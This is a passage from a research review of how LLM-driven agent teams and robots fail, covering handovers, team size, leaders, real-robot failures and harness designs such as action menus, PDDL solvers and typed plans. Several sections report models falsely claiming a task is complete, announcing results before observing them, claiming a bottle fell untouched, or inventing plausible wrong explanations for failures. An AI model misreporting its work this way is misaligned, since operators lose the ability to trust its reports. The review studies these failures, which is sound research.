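| Two people | 2,370 | 93 |
| Person and Llama 3.1 70B | 4,268 | 91 |
| Person and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 3,443 | 92 |

Two people took 22% fewer steps than one person, but two separate planners took 31% more steps than one planner with a single agent. Success rates hardly differed between one and two people, or between one and two planners, so a benchmark that reported only success would not have shown the extra steps.

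Chang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to planners losing track of their partner. They measured *extraneous effort*, the share of successful actions that brought the task no closer to completion, and found that it was 300% higher with two separate planners than with a single agent. Part of the slowdown may also arise because an episode ends only when both agents declare that they are done, so one planner can prolong it after the work is finished.

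Teams of two people were much faster than teams of a person and a robot, even though their extraneous effort was higher (15%, compared with 12% to 13%). Wasted actions therefore don't explain why the robot slowed people down. A likelier reason is that it did few of the sub-tasks, 16% with the large model and 26% with the small one, compared with 59% when a person controlled it. The small model also chose its actions 8.6 times faster than the large one, so it may have held people up less.

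### Failed handovers

Two agents must coordinate their positions and timing to hand over an object. In MECoBench, one agent has to be holding the object while the other is within two metres. The table shows how pairs of agents performed on the sequential tasks when Liu and colleagues removed messages between them.

| Model | Success with → without messages (%) | Failed handovers with → without messages (%) |
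|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3 → 17.7 | 32.2 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.5 → 6.2 | 40.0 → 90.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.5 → 7.3 | 29.4 → 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.3 → 4.2 | 66.2 → no attempts |

Gemma4-31B completed most tasks although about a third of its handovers failed, so it must often have retried successfully. If each attempt fails independently with probability $f$, an object needs $1/(1-f)$ attempts on average. That is about 1.5 for Gemma with messages, which a pair can fit into its 80 steps. For Qwen3.5-9B without messages it is about 10, so two or three objects would use up most of the steps.

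Completing tasks takes more than smooth handovers, though. When it had messages, Qwen3-VL-32B failed slightly fewer of its handovers than Gemma but completed less than half as many tasks. Some of its trouble came before the handovers, since its agents tried to leave their zones about four times as often as Gemma's.

Agents that asked each other questions, such as whether a teammate was at the door and ready to receive, succeeded less often, by 15.5 points in sequential tasks. Liu and colleagues interpret the questions as a sign of trouble rather than its cause, because episodes with questions also involved more objects and more reports of being stuck.

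Success also varied with the kind of message agents sent. Episodes in which one agent asked another for a specific action, such as fetching an apple from the kitchen, had a success rate about 12 to 13 percentage points higher than the rest. When agents divided the work broadly, as in "I'll handle the kitchen and the bathroom", the success rate was barely higher in parallel tasks and 11.5 points lower in sequential ones. Stronger models may write more specific requests, so this comparison doesn't show that the wording itself helped.

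### How many agents?

Liu and colleagues varied the team size on the parallel tasks while keeping the total at 60 steps. The table gives success rates (%) for two models.

| Agents | Steps each | Qwen3-VL-32B, messages | Qwen3-VL-32B, no messages | Qwen3-VL-8B, messages | Qwen3-VL-8B, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 80.2 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 27.1 |
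| 3 | 20 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 15 | 84.4 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 74.0 | not tested | 45.8 | not tested |

For the 32B model, most of the gain came from adding a second agent. The results for two, three and four agents differ by only four episodes out of 96, so four isn't clearly the best team size. The drop of ten episodes from four agents to five is more likely to be real.

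A second agent can help even when the total number of steps stays the same. Two agents have four hands and see more of the home at once, and an agent stuck in a loop wastes only its own half of the steps. These advantages would exist without messages too, but without messages the second agent didn't raise the 32B model's success rate. The agents evidently had to know what the others were doing to benefit from the extra hands.

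In a team of five, each agent has only 12 steps. Fetching something from another room can take six: walk to the room, walk up to the object, grab it, walk back, walk up to the table and put it down. One wasted trip can therefore use up half an agent's steps. Larger teams still did better on large tasks. With seven objects to move, the 32B model succeeded in 38.5% of episodes with one agent, 75.0% with four and 66.7% with five.

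Because the total number of actions is fixed, this test measures how efficiently a team uses them. Someone waiting for the table to be laid may care more about time. Five agents finish or give up within 12 rounds, while a single agent can take 60, so in terms of time even the five-agent team was a large improvement on one agent.

Sending more messages doesn't always help a team. In Chu and colleagues' grid game, Qwen-Plus scored 53.4 out of 100 when agents kept notes but sent no messages, and 53.2 when they sent messages to randomly chosen teammates. When each agent first decided whether a message was needed and who should get it, the score rose to 59.8, with 28% less text. Giving the messages a fixed format raised it to 62.1. The other three models also did better with chosen recipients than with random ones.

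### When a leader helps

A leader can prevent duplicated work because one model writes all the assignments together. With all four models tested in MECoBench, pairs with a leader progressed faster on parallel tasks than pairs using broadcast or discussion. The effect on final success was smaller. The table gives success rates (%) for pairs on the sequential tasks.

| Model | Broadcast | Discussion | Leader |
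|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3 | 81.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.5 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.3 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Gemma4-31B and Qwen3-VL-32B each did better by three episodes with a leader than with broadcast, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4 did equally well in every mode, and Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models depend less on an imposed structure.

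As the team grows, the leader becomes a bottleneck because it has to read each worker's report, track their positions and write their instructions. With a leader, Qwen3-VL-32B still improved when a third agent was added, but Qwen3-VL-8B did best with two agents and got worse with more. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-VL-72B planned for teams of two to eight agents in Pico Park, a cooperative puzzle game. Teams whose agents could all message each other did better than teams in which one agent sent all the messages.

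Central planners did better than separate planners in PARTNR and CoCoBench, but they received every agent's observations directly, which MECoBench's leader did not. Giving MECoBench's leader the workers' camera images helped Gemma4-31B but made Qwen3-VL-32B succeed less often, perhaps because the weaker model couldn't use so many images well.

A strong leader can't fully make up for weak workers, because even when the leader assigns the right job, the worker still has to find the object and pick it up. When Liu and colleagues put a stronger Qwen3-VL model in charge of a weaker one, the team completed nearly as many parts of its tasks as a team of strong models. But its success rate was only slightly above the average of the all-strong and all-weak teams' rates.

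Shared memory needs no leader. Each agent records which object it is fetching so that the others can choose a different one. Compared with broadcast, this raised the Qwen3-VL models' success on parallel tasks and used much less text. It lowered their success on sequential tasks, probably because a list of claimed objects does little to help two agents reach the same door at the same time.

### The same failures without bodies

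*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) studied teams of language models that mostly write software or solve maths problems. It used more than 200 records of seven systems to identify 14 kinds of failure, a classification called MAST. Poor specification, which includes disobeying the task and repeating steps, made up 41.8% of failures. Misalignment between agents made up 36.9%, and poor checking of results 21.3%. The main systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the percentages describe old models, but the categories are still useful for comparison.

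| Failure in an embodied team | Closest kinds in MAST |
|---|---|
| False claim that the task is complete | Premature termination, incorrect verification |
| Accepting a teammate's false belief | Incorrect verification |
| Repeating work that is already done | Step repetition |
| Failed handover | Withholding information, failing to ask for clarification |
| Two agents grabbing one object | None |

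Agents don't need a body to hold false beliefs or falsely claim that a task is complete. MAST also includes the opposite of the wineglass error, in which an agent ignores what another has told it. Prompting agents to trust each other less could therefore replace the wineglass error with this one.

A handover can fail even when no object changes hands. In one of Chu and colleagues' scheduling tests, five agents had to agree on a meeting time. Four voted for a slot that suited everyone, but the fifth repeated the time without voting. The leader kept the slot "pending" until the rounds ran out, and no meeting took place. With a fixed voting procedure, agents with the same calendars agreed on that slot in the third round. Handovers in MECoBench can fail in the same way, or because the agents are too far apart.

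MAST does not include grab conflicts, perhaps because several of the systems it covers pass work along an assembly line or down a hierarchy, so agents rarely act on the same thing at once. These conflicts occur when agents act at the same time on something that only one of them can use. Two programs editing the same file could clash much as two robots do over a bottle, but having bodies makes such situations common.

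Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how a team is organised, and that better models alone won't remove them. MECoBench's results support this only in part. The model matters a great deal, since success on the sequential tasks ranged from 0.0% to 82.3% across models given the same prompts and messages. But even the best model's success rate fell by more than half without messages, and the larger InternVL model did better than the smaller one when working alone but worse in a team.

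## Do the same failures appear on real robots?

Physical robots show most of the failures described so far, along with others that simulators usually rule out. In CoCoBench, for example, the simulator identifies the objects and takes an agent straight to them. A real robot has no such help:

- *Recognition is uncertain.* The vision software may miss a bottle in poor light or mistake it for something else.
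- *Position estimates drift.* A robot estimates its own location from its sensors, and small errors add up as it drives.
- *Skills fail for physical reasons.* A cup slips out of the gripper, or the arm can't reach the handle.
- *Everything takes time.* Someone may move the cup while the planner is still writing its answer.

Any of these physical problems can make a correct plan fail, and the risk grows with the number of steps, just as the risk of an illegal step does. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cola with five skills: drive to the table, detect the can, grasp it, drive back and hand it over. In a simulator where every legal action works, a correct plan always succeeds. If each skill works 90% of the time on a real robot, the same plan succeeds only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

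### Ten valid plans, six completed tasks

A service-robot study from September 2026 shows this gap on hardware. Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, gave ten household tasks to a Toyota Human Support Robot in a laboratory with four rooms. A language model sorted each command into one of 28 categories and then wrote the actions one at a time, following a template for that category. All ten plans were valid, but the robot completed only six tasks. The paper describes three of the four failures:

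| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Fetch green tea | The vision software didn't find the bottle in the room's lighting, so the robot had nothing to grasp |
| Guide a person identified by shirt colour | The person stayed in view, but the software didn't identify them within 30 seconds |
| Follow a waving person | The robot's position estimate had drifted, so it started the next step from the wrong spot |

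Ten trials are too few to estimate failure rates, as Sim and colleagues acknowledge. With six successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 26% to 88%. The perfect planning score is no more reliable. In a separate test of 100 commands without a robot, the same method produced valid plans 88% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54% with Cogito-14B, a small open model. Even with an 88% success rate, the method would produce ten valid plans in a row about 28% of the time ($0.88^{10}$).

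The planner may also have contributed to the failure. When the vision software didn't find the green tea, the run stalled. Sim and colleagues classify this as a recognition failure, but suggest that an empty result could prompt the planner to look somewhere else. A planner that did so might have found the bottle from another angle.

### Mistaking one kind of failure for another

If the harness reports only "grasp failed", the planner can't tell whether the gripper slipped, the camera gave the wrong position for the cup, or the planner chose a cup that was out of reach. It may then respond to a slip by abandoning a good plan and searching another room, or keep retrying an impossible grasp as if the gripper had slipped, which appears in the log as an action loop.

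Researchers have the same difficulty when they assign blame for a failure. One solution is to test a plan known to be correct under the same faults. Joy (2026) did this in *Alpha* with a simulated arm that had to move one block. A Llama 3 model and a scripted planner faced identical faults, including outdated object positions, a slipping grip and targets shifted out of reach. Both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes. Someone who saw only the language model's 55% success rate might have blamed the model for failures that the scripted planner couldn't avoid either.

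In 15 further episodes, Joy deliberately damaged the text of the plans. The language model failed every time and the scripted planner succeeded every time, but the scripted planner didn't write its plans as text, so the damage couldn't affect it. The main result is also narrow, because moving one block leaves little room for bad planning. The two planners would probably differ more on a harder task. The same comparison on a real robot would be valuable, although no two physical runs are exactly alike.

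### A robot that puts things down without looking

*Agentic AI for Robot Control: Flexible but still Fragile* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 as the planner for two robots. Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm, moved tools and a box between three tables, both in a simulator and on hardware. Valdemar, an agricultural robot, ran only in simulation. The paper shows what can go wrong, but it reports no success rates, so we can't tell how often these failures happen.

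Mobipick sometimes put an object on a table without checking for free space. In a longer task that involved bringing everything to one table, it set the box down without looking at that table again. The box landed safely because there was still plenty of room. Without that room, a real robot could have crushed something, while many simulators would at worst have rejected the action.

The planner also made a poor choice when a user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with". It picked a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although its prompt described the screwdriver as harder to grasp. The planned arm movement would have hit the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. The language model chose the tool and other software planned the movement, so both contributed to the failure.

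The planner also showed something close to an action loop. It had a tool for checking whether anything unexpected had happened, and it sometimes called the tool several times in quick succession. Repeated changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

Other problems had little to do with the model. A cable on Mobipick's arm pulled tight as the robot grasped a bleach bottle, triggering the emergency stop. On Valdemar, the planner could check the battery only between actions. If the charge fell too low just after a long drive began, the robot kept moving away from its charger until the drive ended. A better planner couldn't fix this unless the harness let it interrupt an action.

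The planner did handle one difficult constraint well. The robot had to move a box with a multimeter inside, and it wasn't allowed to put anything on a table it hadn't inspected. It couldn't inspect a table while carrying the box, because turning the arm to look would have tipped the multimeter out. The planner therefore had the robot inspect the destination table first and then fetch the box.

Lima and colleagues also warn that without explicit feedback from each skill, the model may generate a plausible but wrong explanation for a failure. To help prevent this, their harness returns short diagnoses, such as that a position is unreachable.

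### Announcing a result before seeing it

False reports of success occur on real robots even when the robot has a camera and could check. In *GhostShell* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled CoCo, a small four-legged robot with a camera and a speaker. Three people scored each trial out of 10, and the table gives averages over three trials.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Doubao-Seed-1.6 |
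|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over a bottle and check that it fell | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Play rock-paper-scissors | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Identify its own reflection | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

In the third task, two robots stood in front of a mirror, and CoCo had to work out which reflection was its own by moving and watching. GPT-4.1 often guessed without moving. Claude often moved only once, and it occasionally announced a conclusion before seeing the result. Both models scored 8 in their first trial and 1 in the other two, so they could do most of the task but not reliably. In the bottle task, models occasionally claimed that the bottle had fallen when the robot hadn't touched it.

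Gong and colleagues attribute the mirror failures to the models' tendency to conclude too early, but the harness may have contributed. GhostShell carries out actions while the model is still writing, and the model can't see the results until it stops writing. If it writes a movement and a conclusion in the same turn, it has to conclude before seeing the result of the movement. Ending the model's turn after each movement would help separate the two explanations.

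The comparison between models is weak. With three trials each, one bad run changes an average a lot. The paper also contradicts itself about Claude's worst bottle trial. The text attributes the result to the robot stopping short of the bottle, but the error summary lists no such failure for Claude. The study excluded reasoning models as too slow for live interaction, so the results may not apply to them.

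### What a verification agent caught

*A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in the proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, is one of the few hardware studies of robot teams that counts failures by cause. The study used a mobile robot with two arms, a fixed robot with two arms and a fixed single arm. A planning agent divided the work, and a manipulation agent for each robot chose its movements. After each step, a verification agent compared images from before and after to judge whether the step had worked. All the agents were Qwen3 models.

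The system completed 72 of 120 runs across six tasks. Three tasks needed more than one robot, and the teams completed 10 to 12 of 20 runs in each. In the hardest one, a robot poured water into a noodle cup, another put food on a plate, and the mobile robot carried the plate to a different table.

To test the verification agent, people moved or removed objects, undid finished steps, or put an object out of a stationary robot's reach. All figures are percentages.

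| Task | Failures detected | Physical recovery after a valid new plan | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 90 | 78 | 50 |
| Tidying a table | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Moving a basket to a shelf (two robots) | 90 | 89 | 40 |

Whenever the agent detected a failure, the system produced a valid new plan. In the basket task, the robots therefore recovered from about $0.90 \times 0.89 \approx 80\%$ of the disturbances, but they completed only 40% of the runs. If each run had one disturbance, about half of the runs in which the robots recovered must have failed for another reason.

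The paper doesn't report how often the verification agent raised false alarms. The detection rate alone can't show how good the agent's judgement was, because an agent that called every action a failure would detect 100% of real failures. False alarms probably weren't a major problem, since verification errors caused only a small share of the failed runs. Without the agent, the system completed 29 of 60 runs (48%), compared with 60% with it. That difference could be chance, but He and colleagues traced 9 of the 31 failures to the agent's absence.

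The recovery prompt in the appendix of *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* has the agent retry any action that changed nothing. This makes sense after a missed grasp, but if the object is out of reach and the agent doesn't detect that, it could keep repeating the same action. The published prompt sets no limit on retries, though it is a simplified version.

In the full system's undisturbed runs, 29 of the 48 failures came from choosing the wrong point on an object, such as the wrong part of a drawer handle. A multimodal model chose these points by picking a numbered cell from a grid drawn over the object's image. Models also select the wrong place on game boards, but here even a small error can spoil a grasp.

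The named categories don't include failed handovers or duplicated work, the most common failure in the Overcooked audit. The planning prompt also had robots pass objects by putting them on a table, which avoids direct handovers, the hardest kind. We have very little evidence about how often these team failures occur on real robots.

### Model, hardware or code?

The share of failures the language model causes depends on which tasks it handles. In the service-robot study, the most common failures were in recognition, which separate software handled. By contrast, *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports 70 real-robot trials per method in which the main failure was linking the instruction to the wrong object, especially with GPT-5.1. Detection and grasping failed only occasionally. GPT-5.1 also directed the robot to objects that were blocked by other objects.

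Loops may be a small share of failures. In a 100-episode run of a benchmark for grasping in clutter, *CLARO* (2026) attributes ten failures to the planner's reasoning. The planner never identified the target in five of them, followed a poor strategy in three, and looped in two. The run had a fixed random seed and a lighting setting, so it was probably simulated.

The harness is a third possible culprit. Li, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, examined issue reports for 34 agents, including robots, game characters, self-driving systems and programs that operate phones. They found 158 bugs in how the agents perceive, plan and act:

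| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The code didn't handle an unusual but valid case | 40 |
| The code didn't handle a small error, such as a badly formatted answer | 38 |
| Limits of the language model | 33 |
| The code did something other than what its developers intended | 27 |
| Unsuitable prompt or model settings | 17 |
| No lasting memory of earlier tasks | 2 |
| Badly timed observations or actions | 1 |

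Only 21% of the bugs came from the model's own limits, but several of the others could be mistaken for model failures. In 21 cases, the plan and the choice of tool were correct, but the tool malfunctioned. Some developers had their harness fall back on a default action when it couldn't extract one from the plan, which might look in a log like a planner repeating itself. A harness can also record the scene before the last action has taken effect, so the planner receives the old scene and may reasonably order the same action again.

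Code may not cause four-fifths of failures. People are more likely to report a crash than an odd decision, and 83 of the 158 bugs (53%) were crashes. When Li and colleagues ran 12 other agents themselves, 14 of the 40 distinct bugs they confirmed (35%) were crashes. Counting bugs also gives the same weight to a bug that spoiled one run as to a bug that spoiled a thousand.

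## Which changes to the system reduce these failures?

Fixing a bug in the harness can remove a failure without changing the language model. Redesigning the harness can prevent more failures by leaving less of the work to the model. In the systems below, the model still interprets the request, but ordinary software does other work, such as ruling out impossible actions, steering the agents or searching for a plan. Developers can combine these designs with the remedies covered earlier, such as changing how the prompt records failures, training a model to read images of boards, or giving a team a leader.

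### Menus of feasible actions

When Qwen3-4B directed the Cleanup agents with raw moves, it fired the cleaning beam at sand and never turned an agent towards the river. Mao and Perrault then replaced the raw moves with *options*, which are short behaviours with a target, such as "clean dirt @ (4, 5)". Once the model picks an option, a program finds the route, turns the agent and fires the beam. The model's menu lists only options that seem feasible at that moment, so "eat apple" doesn't appear if no apple is in view.

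The harness hides options according to rules that a program learns from random play. First, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the game's source code and writes code to carry out each option, along with a test of whether the option did what its name describes. Agents then choose at random from the unfiltered menu while the program records which choices pass their tests. For Overcooked, this takes 4,000 episodes, with about 550,000 decisions in total, and runs in 70 seconds on one processor core.

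In most cases, the program adopts a rule if it covers at least five recorded failures and no successes. "Start cooking" failed all 31,887 times that an agent tried it with an empty pot, so the menu hides it whenever the pot is empty. A rule with much less evidence could hide a useful option. If an option works in 20% of the situations that a rule covers, five random attempts will all fail with probability $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$.

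The tests also have to be right. The first test for "pick up onion" checked only that the agent was holding an onion afterwards. Agents that already had one passed without doing anything, and these false successes kept the program from learning to hide the option. The corrected test also requires that the agent wasn't holding an onion before.

Mao and Perrault then trained the model to choose from the menu. In each round, the team plays several episodes, and episode $k$ gets the score

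$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_k$ is the team's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the round. Training makes an agent's choices more likely if they came from an episode with a positive score, and less likely if the score was negative. If every episode earns nothing, the scores carry no information and the model can't improve. Each agent has its own *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, so the agents can learn different jobs.

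The table gives average results for Qwen3-4B. In Harvest, the third game, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch never regrows once they have eaten its last apple.

| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw moves, untrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Raw moves, trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Menu, untrained | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
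| Menu, trained with one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Menu, trained with an adapter per agent | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

The menu of feasible actions was enough on its own in Harvest, where any agent can earn reward by eating. In Cleanup, it prevented misdirected shots, but the untrained team still collected no apples. Some agents have to clean while others eat, and the menu doesn't assign those roles. Training on raw moves slightly raised the share of cleaning shots, from 95.8% to 98.4%.

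Each trained row comes from a single training run that used an earlier menu with hand-picked rules. The full method, with learned rules, also worked on four small models with five runs each, although the Cleanup results varied widely between runs. The program builds the menu centrally and may use facts that the agent can't see. This may not carry over to robots, because a robot's menu could be only as good as its sensors.

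### High reward without teamwork

In the Overcooked kitchen used for the table, each cook can reach everything needed to make soup. One trained cook did nearly all the work. It chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps. The other cook chose to wait 72% of the time, and the two never passed anything to each other. When Mao and Perrault ran each cook alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned every step.

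The same training did produce cooperation in a kitchen where neither cook could finish a soup alone. The two cooks delivered 7.57 soups on average together, and neither delivered any without its partner. In Cleanup, three of the seven agents specialised in eating, three specialised in cleaning, and one barely moved.

Reward can also understate what a team has learned. In a separate Harvest test, the trained team collected 98 apples and the untrained team 77, a modest gain. But the untrained team had destroyed all six patches by about halfway through, while the trained team still had an average of 2.5 patches left at the end.

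The model's own descriptions of the situation also don't reliably show whether it will act well. In one logged decision, the trained model labelled the kitchen "cooking" when both pots were empty, but still made the sensible choice to put its onion in the nearer pot. In the Cleanup trace, the untrained model chose the wrong action even though its label was correct.

### A trained controller for the movements

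A program can work out a route on a small grid, but steering a character through Minecraft takes a long stream of camera and movement commands. In Instruct-to-Act, Tang and colleagues use a trained controller for this. The planner writes an instruction such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe", then prepares the next one while the controller acts on the first until it predicts that the instruction is complete. In Minecraft, this overlap allowed 2.8 times as many game steps per second as making the controller wait.

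The controller learns partly by playing for reward. GPT-4o also reviews short stretches of the recorded play and writes an instruction to fit each one. The controller then learns to produce those actions when given that instruction, so nobody has to demonstrate anything. The meaning of the instructions matters, since controllers trained with them in Minecraft scored 11.1, compared with 8.3 for those trained with random strings and 8.2 for those trained without instructions.

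Human judges found that the controllers followed 1,670 of 1,800 instructions (92.8%), with 200 from each of three planners in each of Minecraft, Pico Park and Atari games. Vague instructions such as "explore a bit more" were the most common source of failure. If errors were independent, ten instructions in a row would all succeed about 47% of the time ($0.928^{10}$).

The next table compares GPT-4o with and without the controller. Each game has its own scoring scale.

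| Game | GPT-4o chooses movements | Controller alone | GPT-4o with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 670 | 809 | 891 |
| Minecraft (diamond task) | 10.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Crafter | 8.7 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| DeepMind Lab | 56 | 67 | 76 |
| Overcooked | 180.4 | 170.2 | 193.2 |
| Pico Park | 50.3 | 30.7 | 70.1 |
| MindCraft | 50.2 | 40.0 | 70.2 |

The combination of a language model and a controller did best in all seven games. Some of the gain could come from training alone, because the controller had trained on each game and GPT-4o hadn't. But Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B to output movements directly, and it scored lower in every game than the same model with a controller (30.6 against 68.4 in Pico Park, for example).

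GPT-4o's smallest relative gain was in Overcooked, at 7%. The near-duplicate instructions found in the audit of failed Overcooked play may explain this, since even a controller that follows instructions perfectly would duplicate the work. Each game also needs its own controller, which took an average of 23 hours to train on four graphics cards. A single controller for all seven games scored about 10% lower in Minecraft.

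### Giving the search to a classical planner

Unlike a controller, a classical planner checks whether a series of steps adds up to a workable plan, but it needs the problem in a formal language. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) uses GPT-4o to translate a household request into one such language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description lists the facts that hold at the start, those that must hold at the end, and the preconditions and effects of every action. A standard solver, Fast Downward, then searches for a sequence of legal actions that reaches the goal.

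GPT-4o does the translation in three layers. A global planner splits the request into sub-tasks, a planner for each type of robot assigns them, and a planner for each robot writes the PDDL. If the solver or a later check reports a failure, GPT-4o rewrites the prompts and tries again, up to five times.

In one task, the robots had to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the light. The first plan failed because no robot had opened the fridge, so the system added a prompt instruction to open such containers first. In the second plan, one robot opened the fridge but stayed in front of it and blocked the other. With a further instruction to move out of the way, the third plan worked. Planners of the same type share these instructions, so a correction can also help with later tasks.

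Kawabe and Takano tested the system on 70 household tasks in AI2-THOR. Compound tasks have two to four mostly independent parts, complex tasks have six or more parts that depend on each other, and vague tasks leave out important details. LaMMA-P, an earlier system, also passes PDDL to a solver. The table gives success rates as fractions, and all results use GPT-4o.

| System | Compound | Complex | Vague |
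|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the actions itself | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SMART-LLM | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| LaMMA-P | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Kawabe and Takano | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The two systems with a solver did far better on complex tasks, although they differ from the others in more than the solver. On vague tasks, the newer system led LaMMA-P by three tasks out of 20. Without repeated correction, overall success fell from 0.84 to 0.47, while average planning time fell from 173 seconds to 32.

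This system's average share of goals achieved equals its success rate in all three categories, so its failed runs seem to have achieved almost nothing. A solver that returns either a full plan or none would produce this pattern. SMART-LLM's failed runs on vague tasks, by contrast, completed about 38% of their goals on average. For a task like tidying a kitchen, a user might prefer partial completion to none.

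Solvers can also settle conflicts over shared equipment. In *IMR-LLM* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans for factory robots by listing the operations, assigning each to a robot, and ordering the work on each part. A program then marks every pair of operations that need the same robot or machine, and a scheduler decides which goes first, so two robots can't use the polishing table at once. The scheduler runs competing operations in the order the model listed them, so the schedule is feasible but not necessarily the fastest.

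These benefits depend on the model translating the user's request correctly. If the user wants the set of final states $G$ but the model writes down a different set, $\hat{G}$, the solver guarantees only that the plan ends in $\hat{G}$. For example, if the model leaves the shears out of the emergency backpack's goal, the solver will return a valid plan for packing the other two items. Kawabe and Takano also assume that the system knows the full state of the home, and the solver can't account for a cup that hasn't been found. Newer models that plan well by themselves may gain less from a solver than GPT-4o did.

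### What a check can guarantee

Many systems check a plan without solving the planning problem themselves. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026), a language model directs 20 simulated robots with *typed plans*, which have a fixed format. Each step must be one of four types (move robots to goals, hold a formation, disband it, or do nothing), and each type has its own required fields. Software checks the format before any robot moves.

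In one session, an operator asked for a column, and the model correctly placed three followers 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. When the operator later repeated the request, the model placed the followers beside the leader, in a row 4.5 metres wide. The plan passed the format check, and the robots formed a stable row. The mistake was discovered only because the path planner found no route for the group. In an open field, the plan could have passed every check and the robots could have driven off in the wrong shape.

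A better format check wouldn't have helped, because the row would have been a good plan for a different request. Tuzov and colleagues separate four questions that people easily confuse, though a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to another: whether the plan has the right format, whether it matches what the operator meant, whether the robots can physically carry it out, and whether the required events happened.

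Reports of success can mislead in the same way. In another run, the fleet software reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0 was still at its starting point. A revised plan had dropped robot 0 from the list of robots to check, so the message was true only of the robots still on the list. Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived.

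Some of the checks also correct the plan. When the model sent two robots to collect the same cargo, one rule removed the robot that had no delivery to make. When two robots had the same destination, another rule moved their destinations 0.75 metres to either side so that both could fit. It's unclear how much these rules helped. All 18 runs in the main series finished their tasks, but two of them replaced runs that had failed before a software change, and three runs succeeded despite an extra pickup assignment in the saved plan.

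To catch a wrong translation, software needs a second statement of what the user wants. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model provides one by writing a list of timing constraints alongside its plan, and a program looks for contradictions between the two. In the paper's main example, two trucks drive to their destinations at the same time and a robot arm then unloads them. The model's first plan started the unloading and the driving together, which contradicted its own constraint that a truck had to arrive before the arm unloaded it. The program rejects a plan only if no possible timing could satisfy the constraints. Because the same model writes both the plan and the constraints, a misreading that appears in both will pass.

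### Programs instead of step-by-step choices

A language model that chooses every small movement can make a mistake at each step. Alternatively, the model can write a program or mathematical function once, which a conventional controller then runs. Li and colleagues compare these two approaches in their survey of multi-robot systems. The most successful systems for keeping robots in formation use the second approach.

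One test of step-by-step control asked five robots to form a circle with 5 units between neighbours. Each robot had its own language model, and one model sent its robot to the centre of the circle instead of the edge. With a function, the geometry has to be right only once. Five evenly spaced robots need a circle of radius $r = 5 / (2 \sin 36^\circ) \approx 4.25$. If $c$ is its centre, the function

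$$f(x) = \lVert x - c \rVert - r$$

is negative for a position $x$ inside the circle, positive outside and zero on the edge. A controller can move each robot outwards when $f$ is negative and inwards when it is positive. It needs a separate rule to space the robots evenly. A system called FlockGPT directs drones with a function of this kind, while other software prevents collisions.

The survey compares systems with different models and tasks, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the program. Step-by-step control can also work with enough support. In LLM-Flock, each drone's model reasons about every movement, but the drones also adopt plans from better-connected neighbours and a program checks for collisions. LLM-Flock held formations on real drones more reliably than earlier systems in which each robot had its own model.

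A mistake in a program affects every step and possibly every robot, but people can test a program before using it. The GenSwarm system, for example, runs its programs in simulation first. A program still can't respond to events it doesn't cover, such as a drone losing power, unless the harness prompts the model for a new one.

### Feedback and replanning

Dai and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell the model exactly why a plan failed. After the model writes a plan, control software tries to find movements that carry it out. If the software can't find any, it reports which constraint failed and which tasks were running at the time. The researchers tested seven scenes with equipment such as trucks, cranes, drones and household robots, with four missions in each scene. Each model attempted every mission five times, for 140 runs per version of the system.

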